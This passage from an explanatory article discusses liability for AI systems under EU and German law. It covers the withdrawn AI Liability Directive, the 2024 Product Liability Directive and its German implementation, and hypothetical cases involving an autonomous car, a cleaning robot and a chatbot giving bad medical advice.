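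The abstract of *Different Approaches for Liability of Artificial Intelligence* says that Spindler argues for a stricter model, but not who would be liable or for which systems. His objections in the Göttingen chapter suggest he meant operators, since the product liability draft already covered manufacturers. Strict liability for operators would also fit his earlier call for reform in cases where an injured person has no car keeper to claim against. It is less clear whether he wanted it for all AI systems or, like the Parliament, only for high-risk ones.

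The Commission withdrew the proposed AI Liability Directive on 12 February 2025 because it saw no prospect of an agreement, according to TCI Law's *Product safety and product liability*.

### The law from December 2026

The 2024 Product Liability Directive applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026. In Germany, Justice Minister Stefanie Hubig published a draft act to implement it. According to heise online's *Justice Ministry*, the draft covered software, including AI, and potentially autonomous vehicles. The press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* reports that the Bundestag passed the act in October 2026. Products marketed before then remain under the previous rules, so for some years the law that applies to a car will depend on when it went on the market.

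In Spindler's example, the manufacturer of a new car is in a considerably weaker position. A car that mounts the pavement to avoid a plastic sheet has probably suffered an obvious malfunction, so the court would presume a defect, and a broken leg is a typical result of such a defect. The manufacturer could still rely on the development risk defence, but only if nobody could have discovered the problem at any time while the manufacturer controlled the software. If it knew how to correct the software and did not send the update, it would be liable. This also helps the keeper's insurer when it seeks to recover its payout from the manufacturer. The keeper is still the easiest person to sue, since Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving left the liability of keepers and their insurers in place.

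The person injured by the cleaning robot gains less. They have a better claim against the robot's manufacturer, but if the robot was not defective and the cleaning firm used it badly, they must prove the firm's negligence without the help that the withdrawn directive would have given. The rules for these fault-based claims also still differ between member states. Hacker had argued in 2023 for a single regulation with the same liability rules across the EU, instead of two poorly coordinated directives. The European Parliament study *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), published five months after the withdrawal, describes the history of European technology regulation as "a great reversal".

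It is also uncertain how far the new rules apply beyond machines that physically injure people. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* raises the question of whether they cover social media and AI chatbots. A chatbot is software and therefore a product under the directive, which also covers medically recognised psychological harm. But the directive does not treat mere information as a product. If a chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice, its developer could argue that the program worked and only the information was wrong. The injured person could answer that the program's purpose is to produce this information.
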